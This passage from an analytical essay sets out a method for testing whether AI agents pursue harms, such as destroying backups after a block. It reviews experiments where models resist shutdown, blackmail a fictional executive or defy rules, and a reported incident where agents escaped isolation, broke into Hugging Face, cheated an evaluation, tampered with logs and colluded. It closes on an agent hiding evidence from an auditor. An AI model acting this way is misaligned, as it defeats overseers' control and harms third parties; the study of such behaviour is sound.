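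0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.078,

and the ratio falls to about 8.

The experimenter can keep the routes the same and vary the cues in the prompt. One version might be neutral, another might mention an exercise, and a third might describe the agent as a careful archivist. If the agent reroutes only after the suggestive wording, the wording is probably responsible. The experimenter can also suggest a different harm. If a note makes the server's log files the obvious target for a saboteur, and the agent destroys them but leaves the backups alone, it is following the story suggested by the note.

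Realistic prompts also matter because an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason, which would hide any pursuit of the harm. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related doubt about studies that find unexpected goals in agents' reasoning logs, because the usefulness of these studies depends on how likely the same behaviour is in real use.

### Trying things at random

After a refusal, an agent may try one available route after another until something works. This can raise the chance rate well above the share of routes that are harmful. Suppose five routes are open and one of them destroys the backups, but each frees only 70 GB, so the agent needs three. If it picks three at random, it includes the harmful one in 60% of runs. An agent that pursues the harm and reroutes to it in 90% of runs then does so at only 1.5 times the chance rate, compared with 4.5 times when one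 route was enough.

Decoys control for random attempts. They are actions as easy to find as the harmful one and equally useless for the task, such as overwriting a folder of old test images. An agent trying things at random will try each decoy about as often as the harmful action.

An agent can also search methodically without searching for the harm. In one of Lee and McShea's experiments, a person tried to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving a finger along the lines of a grid. On average, the person could feel the heat only within about four grid units of the source. Further away, the person still moved towards the source more often than chance would predict. Lee and McShea explain that the person could see the edge of the plate and tended to turn back towards the unexplored middle.

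An agent may search a server's folders in alphabetical order. It would then reach "backups" before "cache" in every run, and an observer could easily think it had singled out the backups. Renaming the folders between runs would reveal that the agent was following alphabetical order.

No single control deals with every rival explanation. A harm block removes the task's need for the backups and leaves no failed command to repair. But an agent playing a saboteur will also delete the surviving copy, and an agent trying things at random may do so by chance. So the experimenter also needs to use a neutral prompt and put decoys beside the copy.

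### Persistence, plasticity and the marble

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers tried to explain goal-directedness in causal terms, without mentioning intentions. G. Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be flexible, changing its behaviour in relation to its target. In 1953 R. B. Braithwaite proposed that the distinguishing mark was plasticity, or movement towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel used both plasticity and persistence, and added an account of how the parts of such a system respond to one another.

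Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls a system *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. The system is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, and so stays on course. A falcon is plastic because it can set out for its prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it adjusts its flight when the prey moves. An agent that loses its permission to delete the backups and then destroys them through the retention setting shows both properties.

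A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom if someone pushes it away, although nobody thinks it has a goal. The same is true of pendulums and almost anything else that settles into a steady state, so Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. Nagel conceded that if all these systems counted as goal-directed, the term would cover nearly every process and be superfluous.

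Nagel answered that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent. Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. They vary together only because someone has connected them. But the force that pulls the marble back depends directly on its position in the bowl, so force and position can't vary independently.

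Bedau tries several versions of this condition and finds counterexamples. If a system needs only two independent variables to count as goal-directed, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and temperature both affect its motion, temperature by changing the length of the band. If it needs two independent forces that restore its position, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the disturbance and the correction to be independent excludes those pendulums, but it also excludes real goal-directed systems, which work by matching the correction to the disturbance.

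Nagel then made an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. A working governor could therefore keep the disturbance and the correction in balance and still count as goal-directed. Bedau replies that a bowl does the same for its marble. Shattering the bowl stops the marble from returning, just as removing the governor leaves the engine's speed unregulated.

McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, objects to Nagel's requirement of a mechanism whose action doesn't follow simply from natural laws. A governor obeys natural laws too, and McShea sees no principled way to distinguish mechanisms that meet the requirement from those that don't. Bedau proposes that goal-directed behaviour must be good for something. On that view, if an animal kept its balance with a marble-like organ inside a bowl-like one, the marble's motion would serve a goal, even though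 it moved exactly like an ordinary marble in a bowl.

This objection barely weakens the blocked-path test, because the test isn't used to distinguish agents from marbles. Both hypotheses are about a system that reads messages and chooses commands to complete a task, and they differ only on whether the loss of the backups helps explain its choices. Even if Bedau is right that a real goal must benefit something, an administrator can still use the answer to predict which route the agent will take next.

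In practice, a server can act like the marble's bowl and lead to the same harm whichever path the agent takes. Suppose a scheduled job erases the oldest backups whenever the agent starts a large clean-up. The backups then disappear whichever folder the agent cleans, because of how the server is set up. The experimenter can check for this by running a fixed script that clears only temporary files. If the backups still disappear, their repeated loss is not evidence that the agent pursues it.

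Tugby discusses another difficulty, that goal-directed systems often fail. The early accounts relied on observed successes, so they had trouble with a system that never reaches its goal. In an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. Its behaviour fits both the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird. A natural reply is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared.

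The blocked-path test actually creates situations of this kind, and it counts failed attempts as well as successes. An attempt that stops too early is still ambiguous. If an agent opens the backup settings and then runs out of time, it may have been looking for storage space or for a way to destroy the backups.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea set aside the search for a definition and measured the two properties as matters of degree. Their formula for persistence is

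P = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*),

where *G* is the number of moves towards the goal, *N* is the total number of moves, and *R* is the probability that a random move would go towards the goal. An entity moving at random has an expected persistence of 0, and one that always moves towards the goal scores 1. If the surroundings allow only moves towards the goal, *R* is 1 and persistence is undefined.

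Lee and McShea measured plasticity as *Q* = 1/*S*, where *S* is the average increase in path length for each extra unit of starting distance. An entity that always goes straight to its goal has an *S* of 1 and a plasticity of 1. Nagel used the term differently, asking only whether a system can reach the goal from various starting points. Lee and McShea point out that in one or two dimensions, even something wandering at random will eventually reach the goal if there are no boundaries or repelling forces.

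They first applied the measures to *E. coli* bacteria in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. In most of the channel, persistence was around 0.04, so only about 52% of moves went towards the chemical. Plasticity, measured only for bacteria that reached the finishing line, was 0.71 for one line and 0.50 for another. The person searching for heat made 40 runs. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to about 12 grid units and was higher where the person could feel the heat. Plasticity was only about 0.18, so each extra unit of distance added between five and six steps.

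Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. The evidence that it comes in degrees is stronger, because persistence varied within the heat experiment. The evidence that the components are partly independent comes in part from comparing the bacteria with the person, though they caution that the two set-ups were too different for a meaningful comparison.

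The blocked-path test needs the same kind of correction for chance, but the value of *R* has to come from an indifferent agent rather than from random movement. Lee and McShea also say that their measures can't establish whether a system is goal-directed, and that the user has to know the goal in advance. An experimenter could use the measures to describe how strongly an agent's behaviour leads to the loss of the backups, but not to explain why it does.

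### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), a measure of how well a supposed goal predicts what a system does. Entropy is a measure of randomness. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

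The calculation begins with a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. For every level of success that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues find the policy that achieves it while choosing as randomly as possible. This allows for agents that pursue a goal badly. They then take the policy that best predicts the agent's actual choices and compare it with random guessing:

MEG = average log probability under the best policy − average log probability under random guessing.

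In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and it gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

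The same calculation works for the agent on the server. Suppose five routes are open after the block, the utility function assigns value only to the loss of the backups, and the agent chooses evenly among routes of the same kind. If *R* is the share of harmful routes, the two measures give these results.

| Harmful routes out of five | What the agent does | Persistence | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Takes it in 90% of runs | 0.88 | 1.15 |
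| Four | Takes one of them in 90% of runs | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| One | Always takes it | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| One | Never takes it | −0.25 | 0.22 |

MEG is close to zero when four routes are harmful, because reaching the loss is then easy. But MEG has the same weakness as the intention quotient: an indifferent agent would get the highest score in the table if the single harmful route were the easiest way to free space. The last row shows that MEG also registers avoidance. MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent that minimises a utility function can score as high as one that maximises it.

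In a small simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, the measure MEG decreased as the agent's choices became more random. It also decreased as the goal grew from one square to as many as four along each of two sides, because more policies then did well by accident.

MEG instead stayed high for the larger goal when it was calculated using whichever of many possible utility functions best explained the behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it appeared strongly directed at those squares in particular. Likewise, an agent that needs any 200 GB but always takes the nearest could appear to be after the backups if those are nearest.

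MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables the investigator chooses. A language model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt would appear perfectly directed at producing its own text, which isn't informative. For an agent that follows instructions, the variables should include the instruction, since the agent may aim at different outcomes under different instructions. The score can also change when the agent meets new situations. They suggest that observing how behaviour changes under interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, and blocking a path is one such intervention.

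### Objections to measuring goals from behaviour

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, beginning with technical problems. If the grid contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that MEG is 0 for a goal the agent can't influence, so the missing cheese is more of a problem for the verbal definition than for the calculation.

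On the server, a block that closes every route to the backups is like the missing cheese, and a block that leaves only harmful routes is like the black hole. The blocked-path test again provides no evidence in either case, but it doesn't mislead an experimenter who has checked which routes are open.

They also object that behavioural measures can confuse having a goal with being able to reach it, since an agent that can't act on a goal behaves like one that doesn't have it. They say a method by Everitt and others may avoid this confusion by first measuring what a model can do, then comparing its behaviour with the best it could achieve. The capability check serves the same purpose in the blocked-path test.

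Their objection about the granularity of goals is more damaging. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, or it may have learned to look for something yellow. An agent that keeps destroying the backups may be after the backups or any file more than a year old. Describing the harm in advance fixes which outcomes the experimenter will count as the harm, but it doesn't show which of these descriptions fits the agent's aim.

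The experimenter can distinguish these two descriptions in the same way as tidying up a folder and destroying its data, by offering the agent a choice where each description implies a different action. Here, the choice is between a recent backup and an old log file. But each such choice rules out only some alternatives, and there is always a more specific description left to test. In practice, the experimenter can stop once the remaining descriptions all require the same safeguard.

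MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside a system might one day avoid some of these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt it, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The experiment used only very simple networks and their weights, so it leaves open whether examining a language model's activity while it works would do better.

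Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures describe how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. This also applies to the blocked-path test, because its likelihood ratio depends on how the experimenter expects indifferent and pursuing agents to behave. Control runs make it easier to check the expectation about indifferent agents. Two experimenters who agree on both expectations will get the same ratio from the same runs, even if they disagree about what a goal is.

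An agent's choice of route may also depend on what other agents do. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other's choices. If one turns away, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. On a server, a second agent might restore deleted backups or clear the temporary files first, which would change the routes open to the agent under test. Testing one agent alone avoids this, but a chance rate measured that way may be wrong for a server where several agents work together.

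## What have tests and incidents with AI agents shown?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have closed an agent's route to a harm while leaving harmless ways to do the task open, though one may exist. The published tests do only part of this. They show that agents often work around obstacles, and that a few words of instruction can take a model from resisting in most runs to resisting in none. They don't show that any agent pursued a harm for its own sake. A July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems doesn't show this either, because the break-in looked likely to help them with their task.

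### CoinRun and GPT-4

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent gets past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. The agent starts at the left end of each level, and in the standard version the coin is always at the right end. An agent pursuing the coin therefore behaves the same as one pursuing the right end of the level. In 2022, di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to separate the two goals. Their agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

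Ward and colleagues tried out their definition of intention on this result. Under that definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it changes what the agent does. When the coin was directly in front of the agent, the agent was sure to get it but still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, no longer went to the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the same definition it did intend to get the coin.

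Ward and colleagues could not check every combination of outcomes, so they claim only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour. An agent that wanted both the coin and the end of the level would also have kept running, just as the agent pursuing the loss of the backups still deleted the folder to free up space when the loss was guaranteed. Moving the coin elsewhere helps to rule this out, because an agent that wanted both would have had a reason to fetch the coin on its way, and this one ignored it. Of the two changes, moving the coin is also more like a harm block, since the agent can still reach the end of the level but no longer gets the coin by doing so.

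Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, in conversations where they gave it the goal of making a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit and invited a guess. When the user's question already suggested a banana, it agreed and gave no hints. When the user suggested an apple, it approved of the apple and then hinted at a tropical fruit that monkeys love.

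The apple is a control, showing that GPT-4 stopped hinting because the user had said the word it was trying to elicit, and that naming any other fruit was not enough. In another version, the prompt specified that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first worked towards "monkey", then towards "banana" once the user had said "monkey", so the method detected a means as well as an end.

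The experimenters had assigned the goal, so the demonstration checks the method on an agent whose aim was already known. That is a sensible step before anyone uses the method on an agent whose aims are unknown. But Ward and colleagues show only single exchanges, so there are no rates to compare with chance. They also never blocked a route. They could have forbidden hints about the fruit's appearance and watched for other kinds of hints.

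Ward and colleagues also applied the definition to a goal that the prompt did not state. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. Once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

The same reasoning gave a doubtful result in the C-4 example, where GPT-4 refused to translate once the user claimed to know the instructions already. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make C-4. Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised the French text until the user named the explosive, in which case it never intended to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have recognised the text from the start, and the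 mention of C-4 shifted it from being helpful to avoiding harm, in which case it may have intended to teach the user.

A control could test whether GPT-4 was responding to the user's claim or just to the word "C-4". The user could add, "I have no idea how to make C-4," which names the explosive without claiming that the user can already make it. If GPT-4 refuses again, its first refusal probably had little to do with what the user already knew. An experimenter who tells an agent that the backups are already lost needs a similar control sentence that mentions the backups but leaves them intact.

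### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In July 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. Each model tested had to solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, it received a notice that its computer would shut down. The model could allow the shutdown or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and keep working. OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of the first 100 runs.

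Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all of them. Grok 3 and two versions of Claude 4 never interfered, whether or not they were given the instruction.

Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model can't both finish its problems and let the computer stop. Palisade then wrote four clearer prompts, the strongest of which put allowing the shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but several OpenAI models still interfered. One of them, codex-mini, did so in 47% of runs under a prompt that told it to allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished. Interference increased when Palisade moved the instruction into the system prompt, where developers put standing orders, although OpenAI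 trains its models to give such orders priority.

Unlike a blocked-path test, these experiments block the task itself, by shutting the model down. They test whether the model interferes with the shutdown, and nobody blocked a route to doing that. The models had no harmless way to finish the maths problems, so even a model that cared only about the maths had a reason to interfere.

By the definition used here, a model that disables a shutdown to finish its problems is pursuing the disabling as a means. The dispute is therefore about whether the models did this to complete the task or because of a drive to survive.

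Palisade tried to distinguish these by changing the wording. Asking models to let "the machine" shut down, rather than "yourself", reduced resistance in o3 but not in the others. Warning them that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again" substantially increased resistance in every model tested. The increase could reflect a survival drive, but Palisade thought the models probably recognised the warning as fiction, in which case they may have been playing the part of a machine trying to survive.

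One reader reran the experiment with a prompt that treated the maths as a graded exercise and awarded the points for shutting down once the notice arrived. Adding a similar warning to this prompt did not noticeably increase resistance to shutdown. The reader concluded that a habit of completing tasks, learned in training, explained more of the resistance than self-preservation did. However, the reader had refined the prompt on two of the models, so the results for those two are weaker evidence.

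Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance. In their version of the test, a model received a warning after its third request for a maths problem that its next request would trigger the shutdown. They counted a model as compliant only if it made that request immediately, so even looking around the file system counted as non-compliance. Palisade counted only successful interference, so the rates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

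Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no advance instruction about it. Compliance rose to 84% when they told it in the prompt that a shutdown notice might come and that it must comply. It rose to 100% when they also stated that compliance took precedence over everything else and explained how to comply, and it stayed at 100% when they added that the shutdown would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not resist under either of the last two prompts, in 500 runs each.

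The clearer prompt changed both the order of priority and the explanation of how to comply, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The explanation may have mattered a good deal, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept the shutdown. The model's written reasoning gave some support to the idea that it treated the notice as a puzzle. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge.

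Their most informative comparison kept the original, unclear instructions but moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. The later shutdown removed any need to resist in order to finish the problems, but not any motive to resist in order to keep running. Blocking a harmful path can separate an agent's possible motives in the same way. This result is stronger evidence against a survival drive than compliance under the clearer instructions, because a firm order might suppress an aim without removing it. Zero cases of resistance in 500 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

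The two sides partly agree about the cause. In a reply to a reader, Palisade wrote that a survival drive was mostly not a good explanation of what it had seen. The two sides differ more over how reassuring it is to explain the behavior as an attempt to finish the task. If a model disables whatever interrupts its work unless someone has clearly told it not to, a developer has to foresee every interruption. An administrator who forbids an agent to delete one folder faces a similar problem.

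Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarises a larger study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a similar series of problems. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt put the shutdown above all other instructions.

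Thorstad gives several reasons for caution. The task involved no significant harm, it was a single task in a single study, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. He also cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda's finding that explaining how to comply removed the resistance completely, though they did not test Grok 4. All of these models date from 2025, and their results differ too much to be a good guide to later models.

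In their 2025 paper *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues make a more general demand for controls in research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes and were too quick to see human abilities in the animals. They want scheming researchers to test behaviour against control conditions before ascribing a motive. By that standard, the 79 runs in which o3 interfered show how often it did so in one setting. The version with the late shutdown is better evidence of why it interfered, because it removes one possible reason and keeps the other.

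### Agents facing refusals and rules

Some experiments from 2026 come closer to the server example because they put refusals, notices or rules in front of an agent at work.

*Permission Denied* (2026) measured how often coding agents ran into real restrictions. Under a strict security profile based on standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, agents were refused at least once in 675 of 2,051 trials, about a third. The most common refusals concerned outgoing network connections. Trials with at least one of these averaged 10.5 refusals, compared with 1.4 for refusals over user privileges.

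These are real action blocks, and the agents clearly kept trying. But a count of refusals doesn't distinguish an agent that repeats a blocked action from one that looks for another route, and a program that automatically retries its connection could add several refusals from one command. The count also didn't track any particular harm. The agents were trying to complete programming tasks, and half of all refusals came from five tasks. These included building a graphics program and counting the tokens in a dataset, and an agent may well need to download something for either.

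Refusals were also more common when the restrictions interfered with the task. They occurred in 14.4% of trials on unaffected tasks, 51.6% on affected tasks, and 67.8% on tasks that the restrictions blocked by design. *Permission Denied* treats these figures as associations, not causes, but they fit what an indifferent agent would do. The control with a refusal on a folder that nobody values would take this into account.

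*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) used a comparison of this sort. An agent had to connect to a server and report how much disk space was free. When it connected, it saw a notice not to proceed, although its login worked and nothing stopped it from finishing. In the control runs, the experimenters suppressed the notice and changed nothing else, so any difference in behaviour came from the notice. Some agents running on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, weighed the user's claim of authorisation against the notice and still stopped.

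This design would suit a test of how an agent understands a refused deletion. It can't detect pursuit of harm, because the task was harmless and the agent could only stop or continue. The experimenters also found that they had to classify runs by what the agent was doing in response to the notice rather than by how many commands it issued. The same applies to rerouting, since an agent that runs ten commands after a refusal may be working out how to explain the problem to the administrator.

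In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models scenarios in which a rule forbade one of the available actions but did not prevent it. In one version, the model judged whether the forbidden action should go ahead. In the other, it chose what to do next. In some scenarios, a model correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives when choosing what to do.

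The models' internal activity still carried information about the rule when they chose an action. A classifier trained on a model's activity while it judged actions could also tell permitted from forbidden actions while the model was choosing one. Chen and colleagues then altered that activity to push the model's judgement towards "block", but this barely changed which action the model preferred. At the main strength they tested, the effect was between 1.0% and 3.6% of the effect of altering the activity that governed the choice itself.

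This weakens the evidence from an agent that defies an order to keep the backups restorable. If knowing the rule has little influence on its choices, the agent may state the rule correctly and then free the space in whatever way is easiest, and it could be indifferent to the loss. To find out, the experimenter would have to check whether it breaks rules about worthless files just as often. Chen and colleagues scored the probability of each action but did not block any route, so their experiment does not show what the models would do after a real refusal.

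*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) examines conflicts in which a model can keep an assigned goal only by doing something harmful, including situations like those in which models have blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid replacement. Jaipersaud and Creager presented the same conflicts to one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in forms ranging from a choice between two letters to a simulated mailbox that the model had to search.

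They split the usual harm rate into two parts:

share of runs with the harmful action = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful.

Here a decision means either taking the harmful action or refusing it and losing the goal. Suppose an agent on the server destroys the backups in 10% of runs after a block. If every run reaches a decision, the agent chose the harm in 10% of its decisions, but if only 20% of runs reach one, it chose the harm in half of them. In the simulated environments, Jaipersaud and Creager found that low harm rates came mostly from runs that never reached a decision. Counting those runs as refusals would make the model look safer than it was.

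This supports using a capability check, but their undecided runs also include some where the model took a safe alternative or referred the matter to someone else. A blocked-path test would have to count these runs separately, since an agent that clears temporary files has behaved very differently from one that couldn't navigate the folders.

When the model chose between two letters, it became more willing to do harm as the goal grew more important and less willing as the harm grew more severe. These two factors, added together, explained over half of the variation between conflicts that the researchers had held back for testing. A model that sought harm for its own sake would have no obvious reason to avoid more severe harms, so the pattern suggests this model counted harm as a reason not to act. The form of the test also affected the results. A fictional setting shifted the model's preference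 towards refusal, answering with a tool call raised the rate of harmful actions, and having to discover the facts lowered it. A control run therefore has to match the test in form as well as in the routes it leaves open.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on several of its models when the agents got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model used only within the company was mainly responsible. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI called their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

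The ExploitGym evaluation asks agents to exploit security weaknesses in a set of programs. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. A Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's own analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

A month later, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave a different account of the motive. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, had spent six days at OpenAI. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to accept their cheating, including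 by trying to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate environments exchanged messages without permission. According to the report, as quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

The four hours are evidence of what the agents were pursuing. If they had wanted only a way to produce the answers, they could have stopped once they had one. They continued, as an agent that wants more than free space would continue after its deletion succeeds. But they apparently expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so from their point of view the task was not yet done. This suggests that their immediate target was the scorer rather than the answers, and it is still consistent with agents that wanted only to pass.

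The intrusion looks like rerouting because the agents met a barrier and found a way past it. But a blocked-path test needs a specified harm, and nobody had specified one in advance. If the harm is unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems, the agents seem to have pursued it as a means of learning about the scorer. If the harm is the damage and cost to the company, it may well have been incidental. The employee's remark fits this second description and doesn't contradict the first.

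The barrier also cut the agents off from outside systems in general, including some that they believed held information useful for passing the evaluation. An agent that cares only about its result would therefore have a reason to take the same route as an agent that wants to break into other companies' systems. The same problem arises in the server example when the server releases its reserved space only after the last backup is gone.

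Harmless ways to pass were also scarce. Much of the agents' discussion was about challenges that could not be passed as intended, and the investigators estimated that roughly 30% to 40% of the target programs were like this. On those, an agent could either fail honestly or cheat. An agent determined to pass had a strong reason to join the intrusion, so joining is weak evidence that an agent wanted the intrusion for its own sake. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out, so the situation did not force every agent to join, but this doesn't show what the others wanted.

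The 1,200 agents also can't be counted as 1,200 independent trials, because they could read one another's messages, and a plan that one agent proposed could spread to hundreds. Counting each agent as a separate case of rerouting would repeat the mistake of multiplying the ratios from many runs of one prompt.

The account of the agents' motives rests largely on what they wrote in their messages and reasoning, because the intrusion itself fits several motives. To test this account, researchers could rebuild the evaluation with simulated outside systems and change one thing at a time, such as making every challenge solvable or giving the agents a full description of the scorer. If the intrusions stopped, the agents had been after a passing result. If they continued after the agents knew they had passed, another aim would be more likely. The investigators could not run this comparison on the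 main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

OpenAI planned its safeguards without first settling this question. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company traced the behaviour to more than two months before the incident and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes stronger network protections, monitoring of the models' reasoning, and changes to their training. This resembles an administrator who both protects the backups against every route and replaces the agent, which takes more work but is effective whichever explanation is right.

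### How close each case comes

The table compares the cases with a full blocked-path test. "Harmless alternative" means a way to do the task without the outcome under test.

| Case | Type of block | Harmless alternative | Capability check | Conclusion supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, in Ward and colleagues | None; coin moved or guaranteed | Yes, the agent could finish the level without the coin | None on the same agent | The coin alone was not the first agent's reason for running to the end |
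| GPT-4 and "banana", in Ward and colleagues | None; outcome guaranteed | None, since the outcome was the task | The first exchange showed it could give hints | The method detects a goal that the experimenters assigned |
| GPT-4 and the translation, in Ward and colleagues | None; outcome supposedly guaranteed | Refusal only | It had already translated the text | None about intention, because the added sentence also named the explosive |
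| Shutdown, in Palisade | Shutdown blocks the task | None | None for models that complied | Some models interfere with a shutdown; the reason stays open |
| Late shutdown, in Rajamanoharan and Nanda | None; task already finished | Yes | Earlier runs showed resistance | No sign of a survival drive in three models in this setting |
| Coding agents, in *Permission Denied* | Action block | On some tasks | None for a harmful route | Agents often keep trying after a refusal; no harm under test |
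| Notice on a server, in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* | Notice only | Stopping only | None for a harmful route | Some agents obey a notice even when a user claims authorisation |
| Forbidden actions, in Chen and colleagues | Rule only | Yes | Separate question showed the model knew the rule | Knowing a rule may have little effect on a model's choice |
| Goal conflicts, in Jaipersaud and Creager | None | None that keeps the goal | Partial; undecided runs counted separately | A low harm rate need not mean refusal |
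| Hugging Face intrusion | Isolation from the internet | None on challenges with no intended solution, except failing | None, though the intrusion showed the ability | Agents got past the barrier, apparently to pass the evaluation; no evidence that they wanted the intrusion for itself |

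## What may be concluded when an agent reroutes?

If an agent reroutes more often than an indifferent one would, and the controls make habit, repair and role-play unlikely, the experimenter may conclude that the agent was pursuing the loss of the backups, or something that came with that loss on every open route. Further tests are needed to determine which it was pursuing, whether it wanted this as a means or as an end, and whether it would do the same elsewhere.

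### Five conclusions, from weakest to strongest

| Conclusion | What it needs beyond one rerouting |
|---|---|
| 1. The loss was not an accident of one route | A run with a fixed script that clears only temporary files, after which the backups survive |
| 2. The agent tracks the loss or something bound up with it | Rerouting above the chance rate, with controls for the rival explanations |
| 3. The agent pursues the loss as a means | Blocks that separate the loss from what comes with it, and a further purpose whose removal stops the rerouting |
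| 4. The agent pursues the loss as an end | The same blocks, and rerouting that continues after the experimenter has removed every known use of the loss |
| 5. The agent will pursue the loss in other settings | The same result with other instructions, tasks and servers, and with each new version of the model |

We learn little about the agent from the first conclusion, because an indifferent agent may also destroy the backups twice when temporary files are scarce. The second conclusion adds a comparison with an indifferent agent, and a well-run blocked-path test can support that conclusion without further experiments.

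The third and fourth conclusions can both be true, because an agent can want the loss both for some further purpose and for its own sake. The fourth is harder to support. If the agent stops rerouting when one purpose disappears, the experimenter has found something the loss was for, but if it continues, the loss may still serve a purpose nobody has thought of.

The fifth conclusion does not depend on the third or fourth. An experimenter who saw the same agent reroute on twenty different servers would have good reason to expect it to reroute on the next, even without knowing why.

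### Telling a means from an end

Suppose an auditor is about to review an agent's work. Last month the agent altered a customer's record, and the backups still hold the original. If the auditor finds the original, the agent will fail the audit. The agent tries to delete the backup folder, is blocked, and destroys the backups another way.

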